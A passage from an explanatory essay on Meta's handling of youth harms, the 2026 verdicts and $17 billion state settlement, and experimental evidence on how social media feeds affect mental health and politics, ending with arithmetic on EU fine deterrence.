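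Meta's correction is fair, but many girls still blamed the product. The survey recorded what the girls believed, and people can be wrong about why they feel bad. An internal Meta experiment in which people stopped using its apps is better suited to finding causes. The slide does establish that the company's own researchers had reported a problem two years before the public heard of it.

Other documents describe how Facebook changed its feed's ranking formula in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to the *Journal*, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty. A post with ten likes and ten substantial, angry comments would therefore score 310 points, compared with 100 for a pleasant photograph with 100 likes. Company researchers warned that publishers and political parties were becoming more sensational to suit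 the formula.

In 2020 Facebook staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts that its system predicted would spread through long chains of reshares, a change it had already made for posts on health and politics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not adopt it if it materially reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. Facebook answered that the 2018 formula was meant to bring people closer to friends and family, and that political division in many countries predated social media. Even if this is true, it does not explain the decision about reshares.

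Haugen concluded that Meta put profit before safety. Zuckerberg called this illogical, arguing that advertisers don't want to appear beside harmful or angry content. Both had an interest in their version. Haugen also chose which documents to leak, and could have omitted memos in which managers accepted a costly safety measure. Meta published two of the Instagram studies with its own notes, but most of the surrounding record remained private.

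According to a complaint Massachusetts filed in 2023, senior staff at Meta proposed permanently banning camera filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, after outside experts warned that the filters could harm young people. Zuckerberg rejected the ban in 2020. According to the complaint, he did so because users wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. Meta says it prohibited filters that openly promote cosmetic surgery.

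If the complaint is accurate, the internal reporting system got the warning to Zuckerberg, so reporting lines of the kind that Delaware's *Caremark* test requires would not have changed the result. Only Zuckerberg or outside authorities, not other shareholders, had the power to change the decision.

Later whistleblowers described the same difficulty. On the day Haugen testified, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, sent Zuckerberg and other executives the results of a large user survey. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous seven days. Béjar objected that Meta's public reports instead gave the share of content views that involved material breaking its rules. That figure excludes messages that upset a 14-year-old but break no rule. Meta says the two measures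 serve different purposes and that it uses both.

Béjar repeated the charge in court in August 2026. According to Ortutay, he testified that Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, because the company is "not going to make any money" if users step away.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched Meta's virtual-reality products, told the Senate in September 2025 that company lawyers had discouraged or suppressed research into harm to children. Meta called the allegations nonsense built on selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. The dispute is unresolved, but firms do have an incentive to avoid such research, because it can become evidence against the company that paid for it, as happened after Haugen's leak. A lack of damaging internal research is therefore weak evidence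 that a product is safe, since the company may not have looked for harm.

### The suit against Meta's directors

Shareholders who sued Meta's directors over privacy had more success than McRitchie had over externalities. Their case arose after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. Facebook was already under an order on sharing users' data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. It settled with the FTC over the new violations and paid a $5 billion penalty in April 2020.

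The shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which investors sue directors on the company's behalf. They alleged that Zuckerberg and the board had knowingly let Facebook break the order, and that the board had agreed to an inflated penalty so that the FTC would not pursue Zuckerberg personally. They wanted the directors to repay the company more than $8 billion in penalties and costs. The directors denied both allegations.

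The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement amount, $190 million, became public that November. That is large for a suit of this type but less than 4 percent of the FTC penalty, and insurance commonly pays for such settlements. The judge never decided whether the directors had breached their duties.

The FTC order is why the privacy suit reached trial and McRitchie's did not. McRitchie complained of harm that the law allowed, while the privacy plaintiffs alleged that directors had knowingly let the company violate the order. Outside regulation had given shareholders a rule they could enforce against directors. The threat was still modest, since Zuckerberg kept his voting power and his job.

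### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM, or Kaley. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with her before the trial. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

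Her lawyers built the case on design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so they argued about features such as autoplay and the endless feed instead. The defendants objected repeatedly during the five-week trial that the questions were straying into content. (Design liability has since become a tool in its own right.)

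The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's injury. It did not have to find that social media was the only cause, or that it harms the average teenager. If an app seriously harmed 20 of 1,000 heavy teenage users, helped 100 and left the rest much as they were, a jury could rightly find for one of the 20, and its verdict would be the same if the app had harmed 200. The 100 it helped would have no reason to sue, so no jury would hear from them as plaintiffs.

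Meta replies that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. That is reasonable as a statement about the whole population, but the jurors were asked about one person and had heard the evidence on her. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and ABC News reported that YouTube planned to do the same. The outcome matters well beyond the $6 million because thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting.

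### New Mexico's two-stage case

In the New Mexico case, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its apps and of exposing children to sexual exploitation. Part of his evidence came from outside Meta's files. Investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded what those accounts received. A handful of such accounts can show what can happen to a child on the apps, but not how often it happens.

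A jury decided the first stage in March 2026, one day before the Los Angeles verdict. It found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation, and it set a penalty of $375 million. The second stage dealt with public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that damages something the whole community shares, such as clean water or public health. Courts usually respond by awarding money or ordering the defendant to repair the damage.

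On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million over five years, which brings the total to $942 million. Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million of the new sum will go to treatment for young people, and the rest to prevention, screening and other costs. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, so it earns $942 million in about six days. Its share price fell by less than half a percent after the ruling.

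Prosecutors had also asked the judge for fundamental changes to Meta's products, and he granted part of the request. Meta must display regular notices about its safety tools, try to build a model that predicts whether a user is under 13, give school staff a way to report underage users, delete personal data it holds on children under 13, and report to the court twice a year. It must also ask for proof of age from New Mexico users it believes are under 13.

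The judge refused to order general age verification for two reasons. He held that federal privacy law prevents a court from making Meta collect personal data from young children, even to check their age. He also thought it "inequitable and unduly injurious" to impose verification on Meta but not on its competitors, which were not before the court and so could not be bound by his order. Meta said it would appeal.

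### The settlement with the states

In the largest case, a group of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A trial of the first four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and the parties announced a settlement on August 26. By then Béjar had testified and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending the company's record, but jurors had not heard from Zuckerberg.

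News reports gave different totals for the deal, mostly because they counted different things. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). That makes 51 jurisdictions, the number given in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Meta (2026) counts 52 because it includes Texas. Neither count includes Florida or New Mexico.

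JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts Meta's main settlement with the states at up to $17.1 billion, or about $18 billion with Texas included. San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States* gives a lower maximum of $16.68 billion, probably because it leaves out money for old Cambridge Analytica claims. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) includes money for those claims in that state's share.

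Meta will pay at most $18 billion. About $12.7 billion of that is due in instalments over ten years. Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and each pay the same amount. Neither has an obvious reason to pay that much voluntarily, so $12.7 billion is the safer figure to use.

The payments come to about $1.27 billion a year. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, so it takes in that amount in about two days. A better comparison is Instagram's advertising revenue from Americans aged 13 to 17, which researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital estimated at about $4 billion for 2022. That estimate is rough and measures revenue rather than profit, but teenagers would probably remain a profitable audience even after the payments, so the required changes to the apps matter more than the money.

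Three of the terms become stricter if YouTube and TikTok join:

| Term for users under 18 | At the start | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, which only a parent can lift | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour per app |
| Overnight block, which only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |

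As Meta words it, the stricter daily limit may change little for some teenagers. A teenager who spends an hour on each app would reach two hours, the same total as before. Direct messages are exempt from both the limit and the block.

Meta must also silence most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and interrupt long sessions with prompts. The California Attorney General adds that the company must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and that an injunction bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years, and a new research foundation will receive data from users who consent.

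The settlement also bans cosmetic-surgery filters for teenagers, the measure that Zuckerberg allegedly rejected in 2020. The attorneys general present this as a gain, but Meta says it was already policy and that the new part is a ban on extreme makeup filters.

The settlement restricts how long teenagers use the personalised feed much more than it changes how the feed works. The feed stays on unless a teenager or parent changes the setting. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the overnight block but told Fortune (2026) that it was disappointed the deal does not turn off recommendation algorithms that "connect kids to predators". Russell and Haugen also blamed those algorithms.

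The federal judge approved the agreement for the 29 states in her court after questioning lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Massachusetts and other states with cases in their own courts had to seek approval there. The lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

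No court decided whether the states' allegations were true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible, but even a 2 percent chance of losing that much would be an expected loss of $28 billion, more than the whole settlement. The size of the settlement is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence was. The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts are more informative because they followed full trials, although appeals courts may still overturn them.

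### Is Meta unusual?

If Zuckerberg's control explained Meta's conduct, companies without a controlling founder should behave differently. Amazon is a useful test because its shares carry one vote each and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns roughly a tenth of them.

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its subscription service. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled people who did not mean to subscribe and then made it hard for them to cancel. Employees had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the complaint, managers knew about the unwanted subscriptions for years, and executives slowed or rejected clearer designs because they reduced sign-ups. Amazon said that it and its executives had always followed the law.

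In September 2025, just before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before showing them the terms. Days later, the company settled for $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. The ruling covered only part of the case, but the alleged sequence, in which staff report a problem and executives keep the profitable design, closely resembles Meta's, even though Amazon, unlike Meta, had no dual-class shares. Giving Meta's outside investors equal votes would remove Zuckerberg's veto, but those investors also profit from engagement.

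Kentucky sued TikTok in 2024, and faulty redactions in the complaint let reporters read internal company material. TikTok had introduced a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day, but they could enter a passcode and continue. In the company's test, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Kentucky alleged that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through press coverage, and quoted a project manager as writing that reducing time spent was not the goal. TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations and outdated documents.

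Executives at platform firms other than Meta have also put revenue ahead of safety, but how often is unknown. Prosecutors sue where they expect to find wrongdoing, then quote the documents that help their case. If a company had accepted nine safety proposals and rejected a tenth, the complaint would be about the tenth. Researchers would need a representative sample of product decisions to estimate the frequency, and no platform firm has given outsiders one.

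### Can the firms regulate themselves?

Dubhashi and Lappin dismissed the objection that platform firms can regulate themselves. The record gives them considerable support, but it also includes real improvements that no court ordered. Facebook showed fewer viral videos in 2018. It later stopped giving weight to the angry emoji in its ranking formula, and found that users saw less misinformation and violence but were about as active as before. In 2024 Instagram moved teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. Companies also know their products better than any regulator and can change them in weeks.

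The angry emoji was an easy case because the company lost almost nothing by fixing it. Zuckerberg was much less willing to make changes that threatened engagement, such as the proposal on reshares, or that removed something users wanted, such as the filter ban. The theory of externalities predicts this pattern.

Instagram introduced the teen accounts a year after the states sued, so they may be a result of legal pressure. In 2025 Béjar and a group of researchers and child-safety organisations tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and that eight worked well. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Several of the testers campaign against the company, so their judgments need checking, but an outside test is better evidence than a company's list of features.

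Self-regulation needs someone who can detect when a company breaks its own rules. Meta's best-known attempt is the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company funds and that can overrule its decisions on individual posts. Haugen's documents revealed that a programme called cross-check, which covered 5.8 million people in 2020, had exempted many prominent users from normal enforcement. The board said in October 2021 that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. Because the board relies on the company for information, it is a limited check even if its members are independent.

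Meta's argument about the settlement also counts against relying on companies to act voluntarily. Meta says that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another", and that its protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking teenagers at night costs a company $100 million in advertising, plus another $50 million if its rivals don't do the same and win some of its users for good. A company that thinks the block is worth $120 million to its reputation would adopt it if its rivals had to as well, but not alone. Self-regulation would then fail even if executives meant well, while a rule for all companies would succeed. If the company valued the block at only $80 million, it would have to be forced to adopt it even if its rivals did too.

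The settlement partly fixes this by adding an auditor, an injunction and a court that can enforce both. Although Meta negotiated the terms, this is no longer ordinary self-regulation. The settlement is also temporary, and Alice Peisch, a Massachusetts legislator, welcomed the five-year commitment in a statement that the state's Attorney General published but said she would keep working for lasting standards in law. TikTok and YouTube can still remain available all night unless a legislature or another lawsuit stops them.

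## What experiments show about the harm platforms do

Heavy users of social media are more often depressed than light users. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, cite a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. This doesn't establish that social media causes depression, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones. Experiments can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to leave a platform or see a different feed, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average.

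### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, reports the best-known early experiment. They recruited about 2,900 Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and paid a random group $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. On an index of wellbeing that covered happiness, depression and anxiety, they scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who kept using Facebook.

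A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If 100 people lined up from least to most content, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past three or four others.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. Before the 2020 presidential election, they offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

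Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the gain was equivalent to 3.8 percent of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about a fifth of the average gain from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and a difference that large would turn up by chance in less than one in a thousand such experiments. The Instagram result is less certain. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, some of which would look significant through luck alone, and after they corrected for this, the Instagram effect no longer met their threshold for significance.

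The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the study found little evidence that social media hurts its users, and noted that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. The effects are small, but the evidence for the Facebook effect is strong. Meta's involvement is less worrying than it looks, because the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

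The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. The users most attached to it probably refused.

The researchers also tracked some participants' phones. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore mainly compared using Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with spending time offline. If the harm comes from scrolling in general, an experiment that removes one app will mostly fail to detect it.

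### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a test called Project Mercury. The test became public in November 2025 through a court filing for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

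The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and privately blamed the "existing media narrative" for the result. They also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

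Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a statement quoted by LegalReader, he described the study as a pilot to test whether its design could overcome "expectation effects", and said the design could not. Participants knew they had left Facebook, and someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may report feeling better without it.

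This is a real problem with such studies. The larger 2020 experiment reduced it by having the comparison group leave for a week too, but could not rule it out. Still, a failed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, and Meta took part in a better one that same year. Its results, published in 2025, point in the same direction as Project Mercury's.

Mercury therefore adds little to what researchers know about Facebook's effects, especially since the quoted passages give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It matters more as evidence of how Meta treats unwelcome findings. Meta also disputes this, saying the plaintiffs cherry-picked their quotations.

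### Facebook arrives on campus

A deactivation experiment removes one person from a network that everyone else still uses. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) instead studied a network's arrival in whole communities. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. The economists matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health.

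"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to the share with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent. This is about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with the length of exposure, at least over the first few semesters, and was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar traits made them most prone to mental illness.

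The method compares changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score for poor mental health rises from 50 to 54 at colleges that get Facebook and from 40 to 43 at colleges still waiting for it. The first group rose by 4 points and the second by 3, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 1 point. This estimate is correct only if both groups' scores would have risen equally without Facebook.

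In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, who used to work for Facebook and Twitter, doubts that they would have. The result relies heavily on comparing the first colleges to get Facebook, such as Harvard and Duke, with the last, which included many community colleges. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect the economists attribute to Facebook. Leaving out either group makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first colleges, the estimate drops from 0.085 to 0.059.

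Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that leaving out the first colleges could make the effect look too small, because their students had used Facebook the longest. Eckles's criticism is a good reason to be cautious about the exact figure, but even the lower estimate suggests harm. The economists also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids the problem Eckles raised.

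Facebook had no news feed when it reached these colleges, so the study can't show that recommendation algorithms harm mental health. Braghieri and his co-authors think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. For example, the harm was greater for students who lived off campus, who could now see the parties they were missing. If comparison is the main cause, a law that turned off algorithmic feeds but left profiles and photographs in place might do little for mental health.

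### How a small average can hide serious harm

The studies discussed so far all found small average effects, but other researchers report larger ones. Haidt and Rausch, who describe their essay as "the case for the prosecution", rely on an analysis that pooled 32 experiments, with 5,544 participants in total, in which people cut down on social media or gave it up. The last row of the table gives the pooled result for wellbeing.

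| What changed | Average effect, in standard deviations | Places moved by the middle person in a line of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 better | 3.6 |
| Five extra weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 better | 2.4 |
| Five extra weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 better | 1.6 |
| The same, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 better | 4.4 |
| Facebook's arrival at a college | 0.085 worse | 3.4 |
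| Less social media, 32 experiments pooled | 0.22 better | 8.7 |

The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of only 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he included trials lasting only a day or two, in which people may feel worse because they miss their phones. When other researchers split his data by trial length, wellbeing fell in trials shorter than a week and rose by 0.156 in those longer than a week.

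That explains part of the disagreement. But the 2020 experiment had more than six times as many participants as the 32 pooled experiments combined, and it found a much smaller effect. Small trials with striking results are easier to publish, so pooling them tends to exaggerate the effect. Some of the small trials, though, tested something closer to what worries parents. In one, 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25 either carried on as usual or cut all their social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Those who cut down could not move from Instagram to TikTok, as participants in the 2020 experiment did. They became less depressed and anxious and slept better.

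Even a small average change can matter for people near a clinical threshold. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 77 people in 1,000 fall below 41. A gain of 0.22 standard deviations for everyone would cut that to 50, a drop of about a third. A gain of 0.060, the Facebook effect, would cut it only to 68, but among 100 million users that would still mean more than 800,000 fewer people scoring below 41.

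The calculation assumes that everyone gains equally, which is unlikely. An average gain of 0.060 could also mean that 6 people in 100 gained a full standard deviation, a large improvement, while nobody else changed. It could also mean that 10 in 100 gained that much while 4 lost as much.

In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most. The effects on every other group were less than half as large and might have been zero. This fits the concern about young women in Meta's own research, but the comparison was not part of the experiment's original plan, and the differences could be due to chance.

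Some severe harms would barely affect such an average. If blackmailers threatened one user in 1,000 with the release of sexual images, and each victim's wellbeing fell by two standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.002 standard deviations, which is too little for an experiment to detect. Police reports and surveys like Béjar's are much better evidence of such harms.

The two large experiments on leaving Facebook or Instagram didn't enrol anyone under 18, although the 2026 verdicts and settlement were mainly about harm to children. Haidt and Rausch argue that puberty makes the brain more sensitive to experiences on social media, so studies of young adults may greatly underestimate the harm to 12-year-olds. This is plausible, but a short experiment on adults can't test it.

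### Changing the feed

Dubhashi and Lappin worried more about disinformation and extremism than about mood. In 2020, Meta and outside academics ran several three-month experiments around the US presidential election to test the political effects of the company's feeds.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) tested the effect of giving a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. More than 20,000 users on each platform took part. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts. Their opinions on issues and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

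In a second experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, which went further than the change Zuckerberg had been reluctant to make. These users saw less political news and knew less about it, but were no less polarised. In another experiment, the researchers cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

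Leaving the platforms altogether did little more. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, which covers the political side of the big deactivation experiment, found that people who left took less part in politics, mostly online, but the effect on polarisation was close to zero. The polarisation result conflicts with the 2018 experiment, which found that people who left Facebook became somewhat less polarised on political issues.

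Bagchi and colleagues (2024) criticised the chronological feed experiment in a letter to *Science*, which had published it. They pointed out that after the vote, while the experiment was still running, Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of election fraud. The ordinary feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual. This undermines any claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed. It is less damaging to the finding about attitudes, but the experiment may have compared two fairly mild feeds.

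The researchers had warned that results might differ outside a polarised campaign or with another way of ranking posts. The political scientist Munger quotes this caveat in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* and mocks it as meaning that a different experiment might have had a different result. But later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, used different methods and did find effects.

### The experiments on X

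Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran such an experiment without the platform's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in November 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed, scored each political post for hostility to the other party or to democracy, and reordered the feed in about three seconds. The extension moved hostile posts far down for some volunteers and gave others more of them, taken from other participants' feeds.

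After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this with the change in Americans' feelings over about three years. The shift is still small, and nobody knows how long it lasted. But the experiment varied only one type of content, while switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

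Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some users had previously been on each kind of feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

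Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and led them to follow conservative activists. When it was turned off, they kept following those accounts, so the posts kept coming. This may also explain why the Meta experiments found so little. Their participants had used an algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off could not undo any effects it had already had.

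The effects on X did not extend to which party people identified with. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that party loyalty may take much longer to shift than opinions about current events. The study covers only X, soon after Elon Musk bought it, so it shows that a feed can change political opinions but not that Facebook's or YouTube's does.

None of this is evidence of extremism, since someone who becomes more worried about inflation and crime has moved towards the Republican party, not towards political violence. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) examined extremism more directly in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, using an experiment in which nearly two million accounts kept a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. But they found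 no evidence that it amplified extreme politics more than mainstream politics. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, and they measured what users saw rather than how users' beliefs changed.

### What happens to a whole society

Experiments on individuals can miss effects that appear only when a platform changes the behaviour of everyone around them. Haidt and Rausch describe a study, led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, that asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to give up an app for a month. On average they asked for $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. If most other students on campus would leave too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for this to happen.

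Deactivation experiments could underestimate the harm platforms do. A person who quits a platform while their friends stay escapes the feed but misses the invitations and jokes those friends still share there, and the experiment measures the benefit minus that loss. If everyone left, the loss would be much smaller, so the net benefit could be larger. The experiments could also overestimate the harm, because a person who leaves Facebook still hears about jobs, protests and emergencies from friends who stayed, and would lose that if they all left.

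Political effects can be collective too. Facebook's researchers, for example, had warned that parties were becoming more sensationalist. If 20,000 voters get a different feed for three months, politicians still write for the millions who have the old one, and the 20,000 see the same campaign and much the same television news as everyone else. If the damage came through politicians' behaviour, even a perfect experiment of this kind would find no effect on polarisation.

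Studies of how technology spread from place to place can capture some of these effects. Braghieri and his co-authors cite two, one on the Russian network VK and one on Twitter, that found more hate crimes after social media use grew. These studies are the most direct evidence for the claim about extremism, but like the college study, they depend on assumptions about how places would have changed anyway. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened after broadband arrived. They also found one study with the opposite result, which its authors attributed to better local economies. Broadband also gives people access to games, pornography and online shopping, so it is only a rough stand-in for social media.

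The decline in young people's mental health is even harder to attribute. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram produced a benefit about 17 percent as large as that decline for people of that age, but Allcott and colleagues warn that this isn't Instagram's share of the decline. A five-week break from an app that everyone else still uses doesn't measure the effect of 15 years of general use. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook accounts for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under what they call relatively strong assumptions.

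### How well the claims hold up

The strongest evidence is for harm to users' happiness, which Dubhashi and Lappin did not emphasise. Leaving Facebook makes the average adult participant slightly happier. There is also good evidence for part of their claim about profit, since algorithmic feeds keep people on a platform longer, where they see more advertising.

The evidence on disinformation and political attitudes is mixed. Ranking clearly affects what people see, but in 2020, when Meta was suppressing false claims, its chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its algorithmic one. X's algorithm changed political opinions, while changes to Facebook's and Instagram's feeds did not. Claims about "social media" in general are therefore too broad, and regulators need evidence about each platform.

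Experiments have barely tested the claim that platforms spread extremism. The hate-crime studies support it and Twitter's own experiment offers some evidence against it, but no experiment described here measured whether a feed leads people to join violent movements. Such an experiment would need an enormous number of participants, because very few people ever join these movements, and it would raise ethical problems. Researchers could learn more by comparing whole regions over several years as platforms change their feeds, but they would need data that the companies now share only when they choose to.

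## The regulatory tools proposed and how each would work

Supporters of platform regulation have proposed several tools, and legislators have already adopted some of them. European law, for instance, now gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. Some tools aim to reduce market power, some make companies look for harm or pay for it, and others change who can overrule a chief executive. Each addresses a particular failure and may do nothing about the rest. Splitting Amazon's shop from its own brands, for example, would not reduce the time people spend on Instagram.

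### When a penalty deters

Most of these tools rely on the threat of a penalty. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

If a company gains $100 million by breaking a rule and the fine is $300 million, a 50% chance of punishment makes the expected penalty $150 million, so the company obeys. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is $60 million, so breaking the rule is profitable.

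Two European Union laws set unusually high ceilings on fines. The *Digital Services Act*, which deals with the harm that online services cause or spread, allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which deals with market power, allows up to 10 percent, or up to 20 percent if the company repeats a similar breach within eight years. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion under the Digital Services Act and $20 billion under the Digital Markets Act, or $40 billion for a repeated breach of the latter.

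The table gives the chance of a maximum fine that would be needed to deter Meta from breaches of different value.

| Gain from the breach | Chance needed with a $12 billion fine | Chance needed with a $20 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 42% | 25% |
| $10 billion | 83% | 50% |
| $15 billion | Even certainty is not enough | 75% |

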